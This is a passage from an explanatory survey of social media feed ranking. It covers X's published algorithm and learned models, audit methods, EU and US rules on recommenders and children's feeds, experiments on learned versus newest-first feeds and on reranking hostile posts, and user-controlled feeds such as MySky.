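The blue checkmark shows how a preference can move from readable code into a model that people can't inspect in the same way. Anyone could see in the 2023 code that subscribers' posts got a fourfold boost for their followers and a twofold boost for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that this boost was gone by 2025, along with smaller boosts for creators who sold subscriptions. But the code still passed the author's checkmark to Navi. The model may have learned to raise subscribers' scores, lower them or ignore the checkmark, and people can't tell which by reading the code.

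To test whether the checkmark affects a post's score, a researcher with access to the model could score a thousand posts twice, with and without the checkmark, and compare the results. Suppose the checkmark raises the average predicted chance of a reply from 2.0% to 2.4% (invented figures). With a reply weight of 5, it would add an average of 0.02 to a post's score. Bekavac and Mayer include scores from paired comparisons like these in their list of what researchers should request from X.

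Even a result of zero wouldn't prove that the system treats subscribers like everyone else. Subscribers may post more often or write longer posts, and a model could favour them through those traits without using the checkmark. A researcher would also have to compare the reach of similar posts by subscribers and non-subscribers.

Gregor Wiedemann, the researcher who argued on Leibniz-HBI's site that a political slant no longer needs to be written into X's code, says that earlier versions openly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. But code that mentions a group doesn't necessarily favour it. In April 2023 Twitter deleted code that critics had noticed. According to a description reproduced by NYU CSMaP, that code measured how often posts "from specific user groups" were served. Counting a group's posts doesn't in itself boost them, though it lets a company notice when their reach falls and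 respond.

Reading the code can show that a boost exists, but not how much reach it adds. A coded boost is still much easier to confirm than a learned one, because critics and the company can look at the same number in the code.

### The argument over X's release

X says it wants people to judge for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach" and whether the system is fair. Coleman suggests that users give the code and their own account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts. X also invites outsiders to propose changes to the code. Musk defended the January release by pointing out that no other social media company does this. His point is fair, because people know how much weight X gives to reports and can criticise it, which nobody outside Meta can do for Instagram.

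Critics of the January release replied that it was too incomplete to support an audit. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun calls it a "redacted" version that gives a pretence of transparency. Thickstun adds that as decisions move into neural networks, even X's own engineers can no longer see how they are made. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data can stay biased whatever else its designers do.

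In August, X published the weights it had withheld in January "for security reasons", which suggests that the risk was manageable. The objections about the live model and its training data still stand. X has also become more reliable about updates. The older repository received two substantial updates in more than three years, despite Musk's 2023 promise of frequent changes. Mick has tracked several since August. Regular updates let auditors connect a change in the feed to a change in the code.

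Publishing everything would expose the private behaviour recorded in X's training data and let spammers evade its thresholds. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, accepted that people may exploit published rules but did not think this justified secrecy, because platforms can detect such behaviour and make their ranking more resistant to it. This argument is stronger for action weights than for fixed thresholds, because a platform can protect the weights from exploitation by improving the predictions they multiply.

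### Audits that don't need the code

Outsiders can study what a recommender does without seeing its code. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create accounts that differ in one respect, such as the politicians they follow, and record what the recommender shows each one. Other researchers ask volunteers to donate their feeds, or collect public posts and compare their reach. Studies using these kinds of methods have found political skews on X.

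Sock-puppet audits also test the running system, which a code audit can't do. If X published one program and ran another, a sock-puppet audit would test the one people use. It would detect a learned bias as easily as a coded one, because it measures only the results.

Behavioural audits rarely reveal what caused a skew. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 50% of the posts an account could see and 60% of those it does see. Retrieval may have gathered too many of them, the ranker may have scored them too highly, or a filter may have removed too many others. The log of candidates would help to distinguish these causes. If 60% of the candidates were already right-leaning, the skew began in retrieval, and if 50% were, it began later. For this reason, Bekavac and Mayer want to combine the two kinds of audit, using behaviour to establish that a skew exists and code to find where it starts.

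Sock puppets also lack long histories. A week-old automated account doesn't behave like someone with ten years of likes, and a ranker that relies on such histories will treat the two differently. Volunteers have real histories, but people who donate their feeds may not be typical. Audit results also go out of date quickly. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 study by Mosnar and colleagues that repeated earlier audits of TikTok and found that they reproduced poorly and were valid only for a short time.

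The cause of a skew can matter in court. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from being treated as the publisher of what users post. EU law gives hosting services a similar exemption, with conditions. Bekavac and Mayer argue that neither protects the platform's own design decisions, so evidence that a harm came from a paid boost or an action weight could affect who is liable. The question is unsettled in the United States, where the Supreme Court declined in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) to decide whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations.

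### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several of its articles apply to recommenders, and outsiders can check compliance with some more easily than with others.

| Articles | What the platform must do | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender in plain language, in its terms and conditions | Whether an explanation exists, yes; whether it is complete, only with inside information |
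| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks to society, including those from its recommender's design | Hardly, since this is a broad duty |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of the recommender that is not based on profiling | Yes, largely by using it |
| 40 | Give regulators explanations and approved researchers data | Researchers find out when they apply |

Article 38 is the closest of these to an explicit rule. A newest-first feed of followed accounts is the simplest way to comply. To test such a feed, a researcher could set up two accounts that follow the same people, have one like only sports posts and the other only music, and open both feeds at the same moment. If the order differs, the platform is probably using their behaviour. The article only requires platforms to offer the option, so a platform can comply while most people stay with the learned feed.

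Article 27 requires a description, and a short one can be true but leave out a lot. For example, Bekavac and Mayer think the evergreen routes, if X used them, would plausibly count as a main parameter that users should know about, but nobody could tell from the terms alone that they were missing.

Article 40 could fill many of the gaps in a voluntary release. The research must concern risks to society in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the applicant's independence and data security before sending the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger its security or trade secrets. The article neither mentions source code nor excludes it, so it's unclear whether researchers can obtain code, weights or prompts. Regulators have a clearer power to demand an explanation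 of how a recommender is designed and how it works.

The European Commission fined X €120 million under the act in December 2025. It found that the paid checkmark misled users because it looked like proof of identity, and that X had broken its duties on a public archive of advertisements and on researchers' access to data. The fine was not for X's ranking, but the breach on data access affects audits directly, because researchers who can't collect posts can't measure what a feed promotes. The code also raises the question of whether posts that gain reach through a paid subscription should carry an advertising label, which the decision did not address. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that they should. Whether any post still gains reach that way depends on what the ranking model has learned from the checkmark.

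### American rules for children's feeds

New York and California restrict what information a feed may use when the user is a minor. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from showing under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The act defines this as a feed that selects or orders other people's posts using information about the user or the user's device. A platform may still show a minor search results and posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow, provided it doesn't use other information about the minor to rank them. Platforms also need a parent's consent to send notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.

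Outsiders could check this rule with the same test as for Article 38. Two accounts that are registered to 15-year-olds and follow the same people should show the same posts, even if one has been used for a week to watch fitness videos and the other to watch cookery videos.

The law restricts personalisation more than it restricts learning. A learned model that scored each post's quality the same way for every viewer would use no information about the minor, so it seems to be allowed. A hand-written rule such as "show more of the topics this user has liked" would not be allowed, even though anyone could read it.

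Outsiders can't easily check which users a platform treats as minors. The act calls for platforms to use reasonable methods to determine users' ages, and some platforms estimate age with learned models that outsiders can't inspect. The ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final regulations. The attorney general proposed regulations in September 2025, so whether the ban is in effect in late 2026 depends on when the final ones are issued.

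California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, uses a similar definition and also requires a parent's consent. It adds default settings, such as a one-hour daily limit on addictive feeds, which a parent can check on a child's phone. As enacted, the feed restriction applies until the end of 2026 only where a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, it applies unless the platform has reasonably determined that the user is not a minor. NetChoice, an industry group, challenged the law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of it standing, including the feed restriction, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default.

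Settlements can impose rules without a new law. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, report that Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers in a settlement with the attorneys general of almost all the states. Who can check the agreement depends largely on whether any of these changes how posts are ranked, which their description leaves unclear. A parent can see whether a setting is on, but testing a broad duty, such as recommending less harmful material, would require an agreed definition of harm and a record of what teenagers were shown. Meta had maintained for years that making its apps much safer would break them, but in light of the agreement, DiResta and Kramer suggest that the apps may be easier to change than the company claimed.

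## Effects of learned and rule-based feeds on users

Lawmakers in the EU, New York and California have treated feeds that ignore users' behaviour as a safeguard. Some researchers have tested such feeds by switching people between learned and newest-first versions and comparing what they saw, how long they stayed and what they thought afterwards. Others have kept the learned feed and added a rule, such as one that moves hostile political posts further down.

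Many of these experiments report their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely an outcome varies. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.2 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

### Newest first on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) describes the largest comparison, conducted with Meta around the 2020 US presidential election. A random sample of consenting users received newest-first feeds, while a control group kept the usual ranking. The study ran for about three months and covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

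People with newest-first feeds spent much less time on both platforms and were less active while there. Companies get the same result in their own tests. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on a platform and are more likely to keep using it.

Facebook users given a newest-first feed saw 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the usual feed, but only a little over half as much uncivil content. They also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Facebook's usual feed combines a learned ranker with rules that lower the scores of poor-quality posts. A newest-first feed drops both, which may explain the rise in untrustworthy content.

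None of this had a detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. For untrustworthy content, the change may have been too small. NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that such sources made up 2.6% of Facebook feeds on average, so a rise of 68.8% would bring them to about 4.4%. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes a related experiment that cut exposure to these sources by about 70% over several months and also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

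A third experiment tested a simple rule that removed reshared posts. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, but political news fell by more than half, and participants knew less about the news. Their polarisation didn't change.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people leave a learned feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both leaving and joining one. In 2023, X users could choose between a tab with the newest posts from accounts they followed and a tab with the learned feed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had used the learned feed, the default, before the experiment.

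The table gives average effects in standard deviations. For political attitudes, positive values mean more conservative answers or, on Ukraine, more pro-Kremlin ones.

| Outcome | Moved to the learned feed | Moved to newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Investigations of Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
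| War in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who switched to the learned feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the newest-first feed to call the investigations of Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents. Affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, did not change.

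The difference between the two columns is unlikely to be due to chance. If leaving the learned feed undid the effect of joining it, the overall index of attitudes would have fallen by about 0.12 SD among those who left. It rose by 0.02 SD, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04. The half of the experiment that tested leaving also had three times as many people as the half that tested joining.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises from the accounts people follow. The learned feed showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, whose posts then appeared in their newest-first feeds too. Someone who had used the learned feed for years would already follow such accounts, and so would still see their posts after switching to newest first. In a small subsample, people who had spent the summer on the learned feed had 60% more posts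 by conservative accounts in their newest-first feeds than people who had stayed on newest first.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the asymmetry. Among people who started on the newest-first feed, 11.7% of those who moved to the learned feed later followed conservative accounts, against 8.0% of those who stayed. These data cover only 556 of the people who started on newest first, so the gap is roughly ten people. People who had chosen the newest-first tab were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained after adjustment for these differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people to choose that tab and also make them react differently to new content.

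If the explanation is right, ranking on Facebook and Instagram may have had a political effect despite the null result, because the participants had already used the learned feeds. The EU's option of a feed without profiling would also do less for people who switch to it late, since they would still follow the accounts they found through the ranker. But the platforms also differ, and X has since replaced the version of its ranker used in the 2023 experiment.

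### What users say they want

People may stay longer on a feed without thinking it is better. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users about tweets selected in two ways. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

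Tweets chosen by the ranker expressed more anger than the newest tweets (by 0.47 SD). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD each), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Readers felt all four emotions in the survey more strongly, including happiness.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones shown, users rated those chosen by Twitter's ranker slightly higher overall than those chosen by a simple newest-first rule, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the newest-first selection by 0.18 standard deviations.

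Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed built from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten of about twenty. The result was less angry and less partisan than the ranker's feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's opponents, including those that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common.

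Many tweets had equal scores. A rule that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, made hostile tweets much rarer without increasing the share of the feed from the user's own side. Both simulations had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranker. A real platform would also have to predict users' survey answers, because few people fill in surveys.

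*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with what its users care about in general. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X completed a survey on 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the learned feed. They then used rank correlation to compare the order of those values with the user's own, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

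| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, in a repeat of the study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values in posts the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their own values, with a correlation of 0.30 for both Democrats and Republicans. Across all users, the correlation between users' values and those amplified by X's ranker was −0.15, so posts at odds with a user's values were somewhat more likely to be amplified. This result is solid for Democrats but not for Republicans, whose correlation was close to zero and changed sign in the repeat.

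Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People often reply to argue, and in 2023 Twitter's formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, so a user who argues with unwelcome posts would get more of them. This explanation fits the table, but the engagement data contain only 961 labelled actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, as in the study overall, the pattern is based on about 65 replies. The correlations may also have a simpler cause. X amplified posts about following rules, security and tradition and demoted posts about caring. If it did this for everyone, the correlation would be negative for anyone who puts caring first.

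Users mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, so Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the case in reporting that they are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The problem is a formula that counts an angry reply as a positive signal, much as Facebook's point system once did with angry reactions.

### Moving hostile posts down

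A platform could keep its learned feed and add a rule against harmful posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X, without the company's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight warning signs, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

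The test involved 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. Their feeds were unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra hostile posts for another. Each group had its own control group. The researchers deleted no posts, and co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that this was a precaution against concerns about censorship.

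Moving hostile posts down the feed cut exposure to them by 91% and made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Inserting more hostile posts raised exposure by 23% and made people 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates of the change in warmth are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from about 0.2 to 4 or 5 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while using the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

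The rule about hostile posts shifted affective polarisation within a week, although switching X's whole ranker on or off for seven weeks had left it unchanged. Unlike the rule, switching the ranker changes many things at once, including the amount of news and entertainment in the feed, and some of their effects may cancel out.

It is less clear whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduces engagement. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change, but the group with fewer hostile posts had a like rate of 4.15%, compared with 4.96% for its controls, and a reshare rate of 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These would be large drops if they were real, but the experiment was too small to tell. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to The Decoder's article on that version,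 *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

### Five rules over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with more people. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users. The analysis covers 9,386 people, assigned at random to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five modified versions. All five used language models to classify posts, and three had won a competition among researchers.

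| Version | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took a surprising position | Not significant |
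| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that both Democrats and Republicans would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Averaged over all five versions, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues equate with two and a half years of the rise in American polarisation. Affective polarisation was one of ten outcomes the researchers had committed to testing, and the result only just reached statistical significance. Still, the estimated effect was a reduction in all five versions, and the average was similar in size to the effect Piccardi and colleagues found.

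There was no detectable effect on well-being, empathy towards opponents or support for political violence. Even the version that added news did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

The modified feeds lowered active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X. The increase from an outsider's rule suggests that X had not already tuned its ranking to keep people there as long as possible. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without losing business, which fits the companies' own tests of diversity and quality constraints. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on phones.

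Users' reports of their recent experiences on the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow, perhaps displacing posts they valued. The version that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' reported experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five. It was also the most similar to what Piccardi and colleagues had done.

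A rule can target people instead of posts. In a test on Bluesky, researchers limited the influence of the few extreme users who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. According to Northwestern University (2026), people saw less toxic content than with an engagement-based feed and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more.

### New weights or a new rule

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) tested the effect of changing a platform's action weights, using a simulation based on Twitter's 2023 formula and posts about the 2024 election. They labelled posts by the credibility of the websites they linked to. Changing the weights hardly reduced the advantage of posts that linked to unreliable sites, and sometimes increased it.

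Li and Gao criticize the formula for adding its terms together, which lets many quick reactions make up for a lack of replies. Suppose tweet A has a 30% chance of a like, 10% of a retweet and 0.5% of a reply, while tweet B has 10%, 2% and 1.5% (invented figures). With the 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, A scores 0.318 and B 0.273. Li and Gao propose scaling down a tweet's whole score when the part that comes from replies and quotes falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and scaling in proportion to the shortfall, A's reply term of 0.068 would reduce its total to 0.214, and B would rank first.

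In the simulation, this rule moved exposure away from unreliable sources without reducing engagement. It is based on the assumption that a reply is a sign of thought, but the results from X suggest that many replies are arguments. Posts linking to unreliable sites get a smaller share of their engagement from replies than other posts (33.0% against 46.4%), so the threshold could limit misinformation but also promote posts that start fights, though only a test on real users could show whether it does.

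### What the comparisons mix together

When someone on X switched from the learned tab to the newest-first tab, the order of posts changed and posts from strangers disappeared. The two tabs represent two of the four possible combinations of order and source.

| | Followed accounts only | Followed accounts and strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | X's newest-first tab | Not tested in these experiments |
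| Learned order | Posts that Epstein and colleagues compared | X's default feed |

Milli et al. and Gauthier et al. compared X's newest-first tab with its default feed, which differ in how they order posts and in whether they include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 0.12 SD shift in political attitudes came from the ranking and how much from the posts from unfollowed accounts. If those posts cause the harm, a platform could remove them and keep its ranker, but removing them would achieve little if the ranker is the cause.

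Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts, so posts from strangers can't explain the mismatch they found. But they measured which posts X amplified and didn't measure how those posts affected users. Experiments that only reordered a feed are also easier to interpret. These include the half of Piccardi and colleagues' test that moved hostile posts down and the two Uprank versions in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The other three versions in the challenge added new posts. The half of Piccardi and colleagues' test that increased hostility also added posts, taken from other participants' feeds.

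A newest-first feed is also an odd baseline because it favours accounts that post most often. Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in X's newest-first feed and 11.3% in its learned feed, and concluded that X's algorithm demotes them. If news organisations post many times a day, part of that gap may come from the newest-first rule, which includes every post regardless of reader interest.

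### How ranking changes what people write

In these experiments nearly everyone outside the sample kept the usual feed, so authors had no reason to write differently. Suppose an angry post would get 500 likes and a calm one 300, and a new rule halves the likes of angry posts. If the rule applies to 1% of readers, the angry post still gets about 498 likes. If it applies to everyone, the angry post gets 250, fewer than the calm one. An experiment on 1% of readers would miss the change in what authors write, even if it measured the effects on readers accurately.

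Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, bases an argument about the whole field on this point. Ranking rewards some messages, users learn which ones spread, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. On this view, small or null effects on individual readers over a few months are compatible with a large effect on public debate. The newest-first feeds in the experiments would be affected too, because they contain posts that people wrote with the ranker in mind. Milli and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which may therefore understate the ranker's long-term effects.

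The argument requires that ranking rewards a certain kind of post and that authors respond. There is decent evidence for the first claim. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) linked posts about political opponents to higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter, though only as a correlation. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2026) examined Twitter feeds from after Elon Musk bought the company but before it became X. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the learned feed than in the newest-first one. The researchers attribute this less to the accounts' politics than to their posting more agitating content and getting more attention from Musk. In principle, an account of any party could have gained reach in the same way.

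There is less evidence that authors change what they post in response to ranking. The best example is still the political parties that turned to outrage after Facebook's 2018 change, but there was no control group. Stray and colleagues expect authors to respond to better rules as well, and Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that journalists and politicians might change their content. In that case, adopting one of these rules for everyone on a platform would reduce polarisation more than the experiment did. But authors could also learn to imitate the features a classifier uses to detect compassion or reasoning, which would shrink the effect.

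Newest-first feeds also give authors an incentive to post often, because posting ten times a day gives them ten chances to be at the top. To measure such effects, a platform would have to apply a rule to nearly all the readers of some authors and none of the readers of others, as Kwai did when it split its creators into groups. It would then have to wait long enough for the authors to notice.

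## Controls that let users set the rules

In the experiments on Facebook, Reddit and X, researchers chose the rules for participants' feeds. A platform could instead let each user choose. Conventional rankers make this fairly easy because they keep their weights outside the network, so the same predictions can serve one user who wants constructive posts and another who wants jokes. This would be harder in a system like OneRec, which builds one set of weights into its training.

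### MySky's settings panel

MySky is a feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Jonathan Stray, who also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University introduced it in the newsletter New_ Public in September 2026. The table lists the settings shown in the screenshots DiResta and Kramer published.

| Stage | Setting | Value shown |
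|---|---|---|
| Sources | Time window | 7 days |
| Sources | Posts from accounts the user follows | 30% |
| Sources | Posts that those accounts liked | 20% |
| Sources | Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
| Sources | Popular posts | 25% |
| Ranking | Engaging | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Constructive | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Politics | 1.0 |
| Diversification | Repeated authors and repeated topics | A penalty for each |

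The four source shares add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. They determine where MySky looks for candidates, but later stages can still change the mix. If a user gives followed accounts 30%, posts from those accounts may make up more or less than 30% of the finished feed.

Each candidate then gets a score for how likely the user is to engage with it and another for how constructive it is. This example leaves out the politics slider and assumes that MySky multiplies each score by its slider value and adds the results. The table shows how the totals change for three posts with invented scores when a user lowers "constructive" from 0.50 to 0.10 and leaves "engaging" at 0.50.

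| Post | Engaging | Constructive | Total at 0.50 | Total at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a housing bill | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Story about moving house | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Joke about a politician | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Lowering the slider eventually reverses the order completely. The order stays the same until the slider reaches 0.375, where the explanation drops below the story. By 0.33 the joke has moved above both, and lowering the slider further changes nothing. A user who lowered it only to 0.40 might conclude that it didn't work. A real feed has many more posts, so some of them would probably change places sooner.

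The penalties apply after this scoring. If the penalty for a repeated author is 0.1 (also an invented number) and one person wrote both the explanation and the story, the story's score falls from 0.60 to 0.50 at the original settings. The joke then moves into second place.

The scores still come from learned models. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a two-tower network, the design Instagram uses for retrieval, that predicts actions such as whether a particular user will like a post or reply to it. Classifiers produce the constructive score. Users decide how much each score counts, but they can't change how the models calculate it. The "engaging" slider combines likes, shares and comments, so it can't separate posts a user would enjoy from posts the user would argue with.

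MySky's "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows each post's source and how much each component contributed to its position. For a joke, it might attribute 0.45 to engagement and 0.10 to constructiveness. Instagram and X users have no comparable breakdown for individual posts. MySky's code is open, though running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month. In *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, Stray (2026) invites other developers to copy it.

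### Ranking by personal values

MySky's designers chose "constructive" as the main alternative to engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on X in 2025 that offered a much wider choice, with 19 basic values such as caring, tradition and wealth. Epstein and colleagues had used the same values to study what X amplifies.

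GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read each post, including its images and links, and rated how strongly it expressed each value, from 0 to 6. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had also rated, the model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points. A single person's rating differed from the average of the others by 1.07. Each user could then set a weight between −1 and 1 for each value:

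score(post) = Σ over values *v* of weight(*v*) × rating(*v*)

If someone sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 3. Predicted engagement doesn't directly affect this score, but it still influences what the user sees, because every post came from X's learned feed and tied posts kept X's order.

In the first experiment, 141 people completed a survey of their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which was which. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, but feeds ranked by freedom of action only 62.0% of the time.

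In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. People who moved one slider picked out their own feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 61.5% of the time. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, they recognised their own feed in about 45% and 23% of trials, respectively. On that assumption, people who moved several sliders usually couldn't tell that the feed reflected their settings.

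Among the 47 people who had all 19 sliders, 93.6% chose settings that correlated positively with their survey answers about their values, though the average correlation was a moderate 0.39. X's own ranking gave the most prominence to posts expressing pleasure and novelty. The users' settings boosted posts expressing concern for others more than those expressing personal success, and posts expressing openness to change more than those expressing tradition and security.

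The order of these feeds barely correlated with X's engagement order (Kendall's τ averaged 0.06, where 1 would mean identical orders). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. The low figure is weak evidence for that, because a random shuffle would also score about 0 and the formula left out predicted engagement. The match between people's sliders and their survey answers is better evidence that their choices were meaningful. Neither experiment established whether people preferred the new feed, since the main task was to recognise it.

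### Asking in plain language

Some people given 19 sliders complained of too many options. A sentence such as "more local news, less sport" is easier to write than sliders are to set, and a language model can turn it into something a ranker can use. MySky plans to add a model that scores how well a post matches the user's request. That score could then become another term in the weighted sum.

The largest platforms already let users say what they want to see. On 13 October 2026, Facebook introduced Your Algorithm, a tool that lets users describe what they want to a chatbot and edit the list of topics Facebook has inferred they like, as Hutchinson reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026). It covers the main feed and the short videos in Reels. Facebook may also ask people who mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" to explain why.

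Threads, another Meta app, had introduced a similar tool in February. Users had to make their request in a public post beginning "Dear Algo". Since June they have been able to ask privately and choose whether the request lasts one, three or seven days, according to the Ukrainian-language *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026).

### Requests that bind and requests that count

A platform can treat a user's request as a command, which works like an eligibility filter, or as one more signal about the user's tastes. Suppose a football post scores 0.9, the best alternative scores 0.6, and the user asks for less football. If the platform cuts football scores by 30%, the post still ranks first at 0.63. If it treats the request as a ban, the post disappears.

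Meta's apps use both approaches, often in the same menu.

| Control | What the platform promises | Command or signal |
|---|---|---|
| Snooze or unfollow on Facebook | The user stops seeing that source's posts | Command |
| Hide a post on Facebook | The post goes, and Facebook limits similar ones | Command for that post, signal for the rest |
| "Show more" or "Show less" on Facebook | The scores of that post and similar ones rise or fall temporarily | Signal |
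| Your Algorithm on Facebook | Recommendations respond immediately | Signal |
| MySky's ranking sliders | The formula uses the weight the user sets | Command about the formula, with no guarantee about the posts |

The descriptions of hiding and of "Show more" come from Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. According to an explanation Meta published in 2022, engineers trained a network to predict whether a person would click "Show more" or "Show less" on a given post. Few people click these buttons often, so the engineers first trained the network on more common actions, such as likes, and then adjusted it with the button clicks. A request to see less of something thus became training data for another prediction that also drew on the person's likes.

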